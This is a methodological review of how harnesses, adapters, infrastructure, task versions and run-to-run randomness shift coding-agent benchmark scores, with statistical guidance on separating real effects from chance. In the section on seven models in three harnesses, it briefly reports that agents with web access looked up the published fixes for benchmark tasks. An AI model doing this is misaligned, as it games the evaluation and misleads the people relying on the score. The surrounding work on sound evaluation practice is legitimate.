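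Zhang and colleagues quote some of the leaderboard's largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. With 50 tasks, a 34-point gap is 17 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These gaps show how much a model loses in a harness that suits the task badly, but we can't infer from them how far apart its scores would be in two good coding harnesses.

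On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, which automates a browser, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

A harness can also contain part of the answer. One of the harnesses Kapoor and colleagues used for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, came from the benchmark's official code. They discarded all their results from it after their log analysis found real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had not found the problem from the scores alone.

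Epoch AI reports smaller gaps on SWE-bench Verified, of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Because these are maximums, two randomly chosen harnesses would usually differ by less. Epoch AI says that the choice of harness has the largest effect on the overall result, but later in the same post it says that the choice of company serving the model does. The two claims may concern different kinds of test, since Epoch AI compared providers mainly on GPQA-Diamond, where the harness has little effect.

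In a much-quoted example, Zhang and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both numbers from Morph (2026), a company that makes the WarpGrep search agent and so has an interest in showing that harnesses matter. The 45.9% comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which introduced SWE-bench Pro and tested the first models on it in SWE-agent. The 55.4% appears in a chart by Quesma (2026), which marks it as self-reported.

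The 9.5-point gap is therefore between an evaluator's result and a self-reported one. The harness differs, but the step limit, thinking level or number of attempts may differ too, and any of these could account for part of the gap. The comparison reasonably illustrates what a native harness might add, but it is not a controlled test in which only the harness changes.

Zhang and colleagues compare these 9.5 points with the 4.9 points that separate the six best models in the standardised harness. The comparison has the same weakness as their grid, because the top six models on any leaderboard are selected for their high scores and so score close together. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models of different generations differ by far more than 9.5 points, although the harnesses probably improved in those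 months too.

They also report that adding WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But WarpGrep added just over 2 points to each model's score, and the gain differed by only about 0.1 points between models. If both models had WarpGrep, their order could have changed only if they started within about 0.1 points of each other. If only one had it, the reversal shows that a 2-point gain can overturn a smaller lead, whatever the source of the gain.

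### Which parts of a harness change the score

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which component made the difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, started with mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The agent can run the original to see what it does. The changes in score, in points, were:

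| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The components' effects aren't additive. For Qwen3.7-Max, the separate gains from the file tools and the specialised helpers sum to 10.48 points, more than the full set added. General-purpose helper agents, for jobs such as requirements analysis or testing, lowered both models' scores. The full set came within about 2 points of Claude Code and OpenCode, so a few features account for most of those large products' advantage over mini-SWE-agent.

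The specialised helpers worked partly by changing how often the agent ran the original program. On one task, mini-SWE-agent ran it 133 times without covering its main functions and passed 25% of the tests. With all components added, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 3 times, while the extended harness ran it 45 times and passed more tests. But these helpers closely suit ProgramBench, so their gain may not transfer to other work.

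Compressing the history hurt here, but Zhang and colleagues' improved harness also compresses it and still beat their minimal one by 3.5 to 7 points. These results need not conflict, because the improved harness changed several other things too, and a short repair may need fewer early details than a program written from scratch. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed requirements and debugging information that the model needed later. Compression also cut prompt tokens by 54% for one model and 77% for the other, so someone with a small budget might still want it.

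### The adapter between harness and benchmark

General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw normally end a job with a message to the user, but SWE-bench's grader needs a patch. Somebody therefore has to write an adapter, software that places the agent in the right folder, gives it the task and collects the result. Zheng and colleagues tested how much the adapter matters by running OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 through two different ones.

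The bare adapter sent the issue to OpenClaw and prompted the model to write out the patch in its final reply. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the software produced the patch by comparing them with the original code. In the first version of the paper, the score is 19.1% with the bare adapter and 73.4% with the full one. In the latest version, which averages three runs, the scores are 19.3% and 71.2%.

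Most of the difference came from the patch format. A patch identifies each change by line numbers and a few surrounding lines, and a small mistake in these can stop the whole patch from applying, even if the new code is right. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply. The adapters also differ in other ways, including the prompt and how the folder is prepared, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing the patch by hand.

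The label "OpenClaw with GLM 5.1" would be accurate for both results, although they are more than 50 points apart. The bare adapter is deliberately crude, and most people would investigate a score of 19% from a good model. An adapter fault that lowered the score by five points would be much harder to notice.

An adapter can also make a score too high. Zheng and colleagues found that the containers for the non-Python tasks still held the project's later history, including the human repairs. They removed that history and reran eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks. No model's score went up. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The leak had therefore increased Opus's lead over Qwen by 6 points, even though both models ran in the same harness on the same tasks.

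### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Harness effects might fade as models improve, because a stronger model might need less help. Hu and colleagues tested this by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.00 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. With DeepSeek, OpenCode's advantage was small for the weakest model, larger for those in the middle and 0.6 points for the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

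They found a similar decline in older results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. OpenHands, another coding harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Some of the shrinkage is arithmetic, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. Suppose a harness multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 1.65 on every task. It would raise a score of 50% to 62%, but a score of 90% only to 94% and a score of 5% only to 8%. The same improvement in odds adds the most points in the middle of the scale. This can't fully explain the OpenHands results, because the newer model also gained less in odds. OpenHands multiplied the odds by about 1.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 1.3 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

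Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they repeated the comparison on less familiar tasks, 70 from ProgramBench and the 54 in GitTaskBench, which asks the agent to use existing code to reach an open-ended goal. Weak models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, and stronger ones gained more. On the full ProgramBench, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.80 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 7.34 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models had gained very little from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro. One explanation Hu and colleagues offer is that developers have trained recent models on repair tasks like those in SWE-bench, so they no longer need a harness to guide them through the steps.

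Other results are just as mixed on whether the harness matters less for stronger models. Epoch AI says that harness effects are larger for weaker models. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But for their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed in full differed by 9 points between harnesses. Starace found the largest gap for the strongest Claude model in the study.

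CORE-Bench gives another reason to doubt a general decline. The leaderboard's team had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the specialised harness that had mostly beaten the generalist one with earlier models. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed that the same model did far better in a harness using Claude Code. The team checked the results and declared the benchmark solved. Corrections to the grading account for part of the gain, but CORE-Agent, which had suited older models, was also lowering the newer model's score.

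The evidence suggests that harness gains shrink as models improve when the task is repairing a single bug. It doesn't suggest this for longer, more open tasks, so a tester can't assume that a strong model will do equally well on them in any reasonable harness. A nearly solved benchmark can't be used to test whether harness gains shrink as models improve. On a newer version of SWE-bench Pro, for example, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% in Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% in mini-SWE-agent, so a different harness could add less than one point to either score.

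## Telling a harness effect from chance and from the machine

If a model scores 62% in one harness and 65% in another, the simplest check is to run the first harness again. If the rerun also gives 65%, a three-point gap can arise without any change to the model or harness. Many harness comparisons lack this check because they run each model in each harness only once.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three production harnesses (finished products that programmers already use) and reran many of the pairings to measure how much the results varied by chance. Swapping the harness usually changed the results about as much as a rerun did, although a few pairings of model and harness stood out.

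### Ten runs of the same set-up

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the set-up's average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A gain of 2 or 3 points between two single runs can therefore be due to chance.

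Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In one run, the model searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

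Total scores vary less from run to run than results on individual tasks, because gains and losses mostly cancel. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. The scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

The gap between the best and worst run also grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average gap is about 1.7 points for two runs, 3.5 for five and 4.6 for ten. Five equally good harnesses, each run once, would therefore show an average gap of about 3.5 points between the best and worst scores.

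### How small a difference the tasks can reveal

The standard error of a pass rate estimates how far it is likely to be from the rate on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 7.5 points for a pass rate of 50% on 45 tasks and 1.9 points for 80% on 445 tasks. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 45 tasks is compatible with a true pass rate of about 35% to 65%.

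Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks is more precise, because an easy or hard selection affects both. A paired comparison uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ. If b tasks pass only in harness 1 and c pass only in harness 2, the difference in pass rate is (b − c)/n. If the harnesses are equally good, the standard error of that difference is about

√(b + c)/n

Two runs on 45 tasks typically disagree on about six of them, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is √6/45, or 5.4 points. Treating the runs as unrelated would give 10.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated one coding task 52 times per pairing. It credits Miller (2024) with setting out error bars and paired comparisons for language-model tests.

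McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin. If all six favour the same harness, the probability of a split that uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64, or p = 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of five to one gives p = 14/64, or 0.22. With six disagreements, the result is significant only if all six favour the same harness, which on 45 tasks is a difference of 13.3 percentage points.

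On 391 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code that it failed in mini-SWE-agent, and 3 in mini-SWE-agent that it failed in Claude Code. The net difference of 8 tasks is 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.057). Liu and Han made three such comparisons for this model, which makes a chance difference more likely, and correcting for that raises p to 0.17.

Liu and Han calculated the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, for a flip rate of 14%. With 45 tasks, the test detects a difference of 12.9 points only half the time. Even if every disagreement favoured the same harness, it would detect the difference only 62% of the time, because some pairs of runs have fewer than six disagreements, too few for the test to detect a difference. With about 445 tasks, it detects a difference of 5.2 points 80% of the time.

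The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is approximately 2.8 × √(f/n), where f is the flip rate and n is the number of tasks. At a flip rate of 14%, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,700 tasks, more than the full SWE-bench contains.

The alternative is to repeat the runs. Assuming the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. More runs average out the randomness in the agent but don't add tasks, so they can show which agent is better on these 500 tasks but not whether it would be better on others.

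### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two provide file tools and long instructions, and they compress the history when it grows too long. Mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell. All three had a limit of 300 steps. They also had no network access beyond the model, because agents with web access had looked up the published fixes.

They dropped eight tasks that need a public web service and divided the other 492 by difficulty. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour. The table shows how many they solved, with reruns separated by commas:

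| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three harnesses had the highest average on two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model. The harnesses' averages over all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points. The reruns matter because a gap in one run may not recur. HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode in the first run, but it solved 24 in every harness in the second.

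On these tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both reruns and harness swaps. Swapping the model within one harness raised the rate to 26%. The edits followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same source files, reruns averaged 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74.

A similar flip rate doesn't prove that two harnesses are equally good. Suppose a new harness raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% on every task. The expected flip rate between the two harnesses is still 50%, the same as for a rerun of the original harness. The flip rates are better evidence that different harnesses don't reliably solve different tasks. Liu and Han checked this directly with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7.

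To look for smaller differences in pass rate, they ran four of the models on the other 447 tasks, of which about 445 could be scored. The differences, in points, were as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
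| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

For eight of the twelve differences, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Liu and Han had planned to use a margin of 10 points, but tightened it to 5 when they already had the data from these tasks.

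Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, which is surprisingly close for two such different designs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sent about 800.

A single run can be misleading, even with 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was significant even after correction (p = 0.024). Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points and not significant. A researcher with only the second run could have reported a harness effect.

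Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 questions about financial data. On the spreadsheets, they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On the data questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### The pairings that stood out

OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is very probably real. It exceeds the 5-point difference that the larger task set can reliably detect. Each harness had only one run in that comparison, but a separate run of OpenCode without its search program also finished 6 to 7 points behind the other harnesses.

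The likely cause is a 32,000-token limit on each reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. On these tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed, mostly without changing any files. One attempt in Claude Code ended that way, and none did in mini-SWE-agent.

Two experiments failed to confirm this explanation. Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, and the number of successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). They also made OpenCode prompt the model to continue, and tested the change on 41 tasks where its first attempt had failed after hitting the limit or changing no files. The modified version succeeded in 63% of attempts, but the unmodified version succeeded in 59% when they ran it again on the same tasks, so the recoveries were mostly due to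 trying again.

OpenCode's time limit was also shorter than Claude Code's, but this doesn't explain the deficit. No OpenCode attempt on the larger set reached the limit. On the hard tasks, a longer limit eliminated all the timeouts and changed the number of successes by one.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This was the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, so it probably overstates the true effect. OpenCode's lead was under 2 points on the larger set and would be about 3 over all the scored tasks together. Liu and Han do not identify a cause.

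The effect of switching off a model's thinking also depended on the harness. On the hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with thinking off lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 to 3 in the other two harnesses. The loss has a p-value of 0.04 before any correction, so the experiment needs repeating.

### The effect on cost

Changing the harness often affected cost more than score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode, and 4.0 times as much in the rerun. Claude Code solved the task in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost only 3% more than the cheapest.

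Token use depends on how much text the harness sends at each step, how much of the history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. A harness with short instructions can still use many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per hard task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because the harness resends a growing history with each extra step.

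Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report that harnesses differed much more in token use than in score. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. For the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The interval for the 8-point difference just reached zero, and the intervals for the smaller differences all included it. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

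The factor of 40 is probably too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figure is about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. That would barely cover mini-SWE-agent's short instructions, let alone the history, which a harness normally resends every turn. Goose's count may leave out much of that repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause, but they consider the ratio robust.

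New versions of a harness can also use more tokens without a clear gain in score. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness, with the same model. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The score did not rise significantly from the early releases to the late ones, but token use nearly doubled.

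That result doesn't rule out a modest improvement, since 50 tasks are few. The limit of ten minutes per task may also have held back later releases, which made more tool calls. Liu and Han found something similar with a year-old release of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks with the old release and 35 or 36 with the current one, but the old release cost 44% as much to run. Most of that saving probably came from the old release leaving thinking off by default.

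### The machine and the version of the tasks

An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 points (p < 0.01) between the machines with the most and the fewest resources. That gap is larger than most of the harness differences in Liu and Han's study.

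ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes a test in which Anthropic compared six resource configurations. Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes from brief peaks in memory use. Beyond that, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

A tight memory limit can also favour some models. An agent that starts by installing large packages may run out of memory before it writes any code, while one that does the calculation with Python's standard library succeeds. The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. When Anthropic gave agents five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

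Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. Vats and Golev allowed 15 minutes on their tasks, and 10 of OpenCode's 50 attempts with MiniMax M2.5 failed because they ran out of time. A longer limit might have changed how the harnesses ranked.

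Repairs to the tasks can raise scores even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published the repaired version as 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Comparing a score from version 2.0 in one harness with a score from version 2.1 in another could therefore show a large gap that the harness did not cause. A rerun on the same machine and task version would not reveal this.

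### Why other studies found larger effects

Several studies in the previous section found harness effects of 10 to 50 points, far more than Liu and Han usually found. Part of the disagreement is about the ratio of the model's effect to the harness's, and comes from the choice of models. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tested agents on professional tasks, many of which need desktop software. Full-pass rates spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with GPT-5.5, and 16.8 points across 14 models with the OpenClaw harness. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness.

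But the 14 models include some weak ones, and the five best span only 7.0 points. As with Zhang and colleagues' 3×3 grid, the ratio depends on which models are included. This dependence does not explain why the harness effect itself, measured in points, was larger in some studies.

Chance explains some of those larger gaps, especially where researchers ran each pairing once and reported the best and worst of many harnesses. Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns show that chance can easily produce gaps of several points but not the largest effects. In their data, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, another research harness. With ten runs of each, the 28.6-point gap is nearly 50 times its standard error. *When Agents Fail* (2026) can separate such interactions from chance because it uses four attempts at every task for each pairing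 of model and harness.

A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also have a very large effect. Zheng and colleagues raised OpenClaw's score from about 19% to over 70% with a better adapter. Liu and Han found a smaller effect in OpenCode, which downloads its search program on first use and can't do so without a network. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks was 11 points lower without the program, although on 45 tasks that gap could be partly chance. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main comparison.

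Harnesses built for an experiment may differ from each other more than finished products do, because production harnesses all let a model work for a long time and recover from ordinary errors. On the hard tasks, models in Liu and Han's study often needed more than the 50 steps that Zhang and colleagues allowed. This makes it more plausible that the step limit widened the gaps in Zhang and colleagues' grid, but that is conjecture until someone repeats the grid with a higher limit. A lack of features alone is a weaker explanation, because mini-SWE-agent has very few features and kept up with Claude Code.

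However, even production harnesses can produce very different scores. Sun and colleagues list GPT-5.4 at 7.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and at 20.5% in OpenClaw. The 13.3-point gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 4.9-point comparison doesn't include this gap because it covers only GPT-5.5.

The type of task may matter too, as harness gaps can be wider on tasks other than bug repair. With the strongest models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent was much larger on Hu and colleagues' whole-program tasks than on their repair tasks. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, the median gap between a model's best and worst of five harnesses was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. Chance alone would produce a median gap that large only if the standard deviation between reruns were about 3.7 points, more than twice the median on SWE-bench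 Verified. Liu and Han's spreadsheet and data tests found no such widening, but they used only one model. The gaps may be wider on other tasks because developers have trained their models heavily on bug repair, but this is still conjecture.

Training in a particular harness is another possible cause. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is not inevitable. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, scored 34.4% there and 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature. Devstral-2's much larger gap might come from a tool format it had not learned, but nobody has tested this. Devstral-2 could solve many of the tasks in R2E-Gym, since its score there at temperature 0 rose from 35% with one attempt to 60% when any of five attempts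 counted.

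## Choosing the harness for the question being asked

The right harness depends on what the score is for. A harness that ranks models fairly may still understate what one of them can do.

### Three quantities, three winners

A benchmark score can estimate at least three quantities. The common-harness score is B(M, H*), where H* is one harness that the tester applies to every model. The best score is

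max B(M, H), over every harness H in a stated set that stays within the budget,

and the average score over n stated harnesses is

[B(M, H₁) + B(M, H₂) + … + B(M, Hₙ)] / n.

If people use some of the harnesses much more than others, the tester can weight the average by use.

In the three-by-three grid from Zhang and colleagues, each quantity has a different winner. Here the common harness is their improved one, and the scores are in per cent:

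| Model | Common harness | Best of three | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Kimi K2.6 scores highest in the common harness, GLM-5.1 has the highest single score in any harness, and GPT-5.4 has the highest average. Their leads are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8 points respectively on 100 tasks, all small enough to be chance. The example therefore illustrates the logic but doesn't show which model is better.

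The best score depends on the budget. Kimi K2.6 cost $24.29 to run in the minimal harness, $30.45 in the improved one and $33.83 in the full one. A limit of $25 per model-harness pairing would restrict it to the minimal harness and cut its best score from 60.5% to 52.0%. The same limit would not change GPT-5.4's best score, because GPT-5.4 was most expensive in the minimal harness, where it also scored lowest.

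The average depends on which harnesses are in the set. Without the minimal harness, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 tie at 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled measure of how different two harnesses are. An average over a set with three near-copies of one design would count that design three times.

Chance also inflates the best score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score from three equally good harnesses will be about 1.3 points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score from another.

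### One harness for every model

Running every model in the same harness is the simplest way to compare them, because a better set of tools can't explain the winner's lead. Epoch AI favours this approach for comparing models but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of capability.

The objection to a common harness is that it may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons made with a common harness but point out that the ranking holds only for that harness. They also reject adding more benchmarks as a way to average out the problem, because each benchmark has its own harness and the effects may not cancel.

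The choice of shared harness can also determine how large the gap between models looks. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compared Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models on converting 153 legislative documents to XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Their overall scores ranged from 0.677 to 0.807 without a harness, and from 0.946 to 0.954 in the full system, which breaks the job into smaller steps.

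An intermediate harness gave the models a tool for putting legal citations into standard form. The stronger models used it successfully straight away, but the weakest caught up only in the full system. The scores cover only runs that produced a usable document, so they may overstate the performance of a model that often failed completely. Even so, paying for the largest model makes sense mainly for customers who lack the full system.

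A tester can partly answer the objection by using two common harnesses with different designs, such as one with only a shell and one with file tools and planning. If the same model leads clearly in both, the ranking is less likely to depend on the harness. If the order changes, the tester should report both results instead of choosing one.

### The harness that users get

People who use a model for programming often run it in its developer's own product, so a score in that native harness is closer to what they will experience. One could argue that separating the model from the harness is artificial, since customers use both together. Zhang and colleagues agree for deployment, but reply that comparing models still requires isolating the model's contribution.

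Comparing two agents in their native harnesses doesn't separate the models from the harnesses. If one company's agent leads by five points, the company may have the better model, the better harness or a model that it trained for its own tools. A native harness may also call a second model. Claude Code's default settings can send quick jobs such as finding files to a smaller model, according to Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. A tester who wants a score for one model therefore has to check which models ran.

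A model's native harness doesn't always give it the highest score. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest was 58.0%, in Claude Code, its native harness. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness, and 79.8% in ForgeCode. These are leaderboard entries from different organisations, and a company competing for a high place has a reason to adapt its harness to the benchmark. The 21.8-point gap between ForgeCode and Claude Code may therefore overstate how much better ForgeCode is at ordinary work.

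METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared native harnesses with its own because sceptics suspected that its harnesses were limiting the models' performance. Most of its measurements use two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action is carried out.

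METR (2026) measured the 50% time horizons of two models in both kinds of harness. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR then bootstrapped the results, repeatedly drawing random samples from them and recalculating the horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

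METR also checked whether the token limit had held Claude Code back. Opus's results were still improving near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR raised it to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. One likely reason Claude Code and Codex showed no advantage is that they are designed for a user to check in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a fully automated test by offering to do more if the user wanted.

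METR concluded that the choice of harness probably doesn't make a huge difference for other recent models. The evidence for this is limited because a non-significant difference can still be fairly large, the two models tested are now old, and METR's adaptations of the native harnesses were rough in places.

A buyer has less need to separate the model's effect on a score from the harness's. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends that buyers use public scores to rule out weak models, then test the rest on their own tasks in their own harness. It suggests starting with five to ten typical tasks. That is enough to expose a serious failure but not to separate two good agents, since a statistically significant difference requires at least six tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails, all favoring the same agent.

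An agent's usefulness also depends on how much attention it requires from its user. Vats and Golev count the turns in which an agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command, and argue that these turns burden a supervising user. An agent that solves as many tasks as another but takes more of these turns may be the worse choice.

### Why danger tests need more elicitation than rankings

In a test for dangerous capabilities, one genuine success in any harness can show that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the harness was poor. On GAIA's harder questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse in ReAct than in the best of Starace's harnesses. If those questions had measured a dangerous ability, a test in ReAct alone would have understated it.

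A danger test therefore needs strong elicitation. The tester should try several harnesses, repair obvious faults and allow as large a budget as a determined user might have. Even then, the best score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later build a better harness.

Extra work on one model introduces error into a ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, and a week of tuning the harness would add six points to either one's score. If the tester tunes it for only one model, that model will appear to lead by six points. Equal treatment can mean using the same harness for both models or doing the same amount of tuning for each. Equal tuning is fairer to a model with unusual requirements, but it is hard to verify, because a week of tuning may achieve more when the tester knows the model well.

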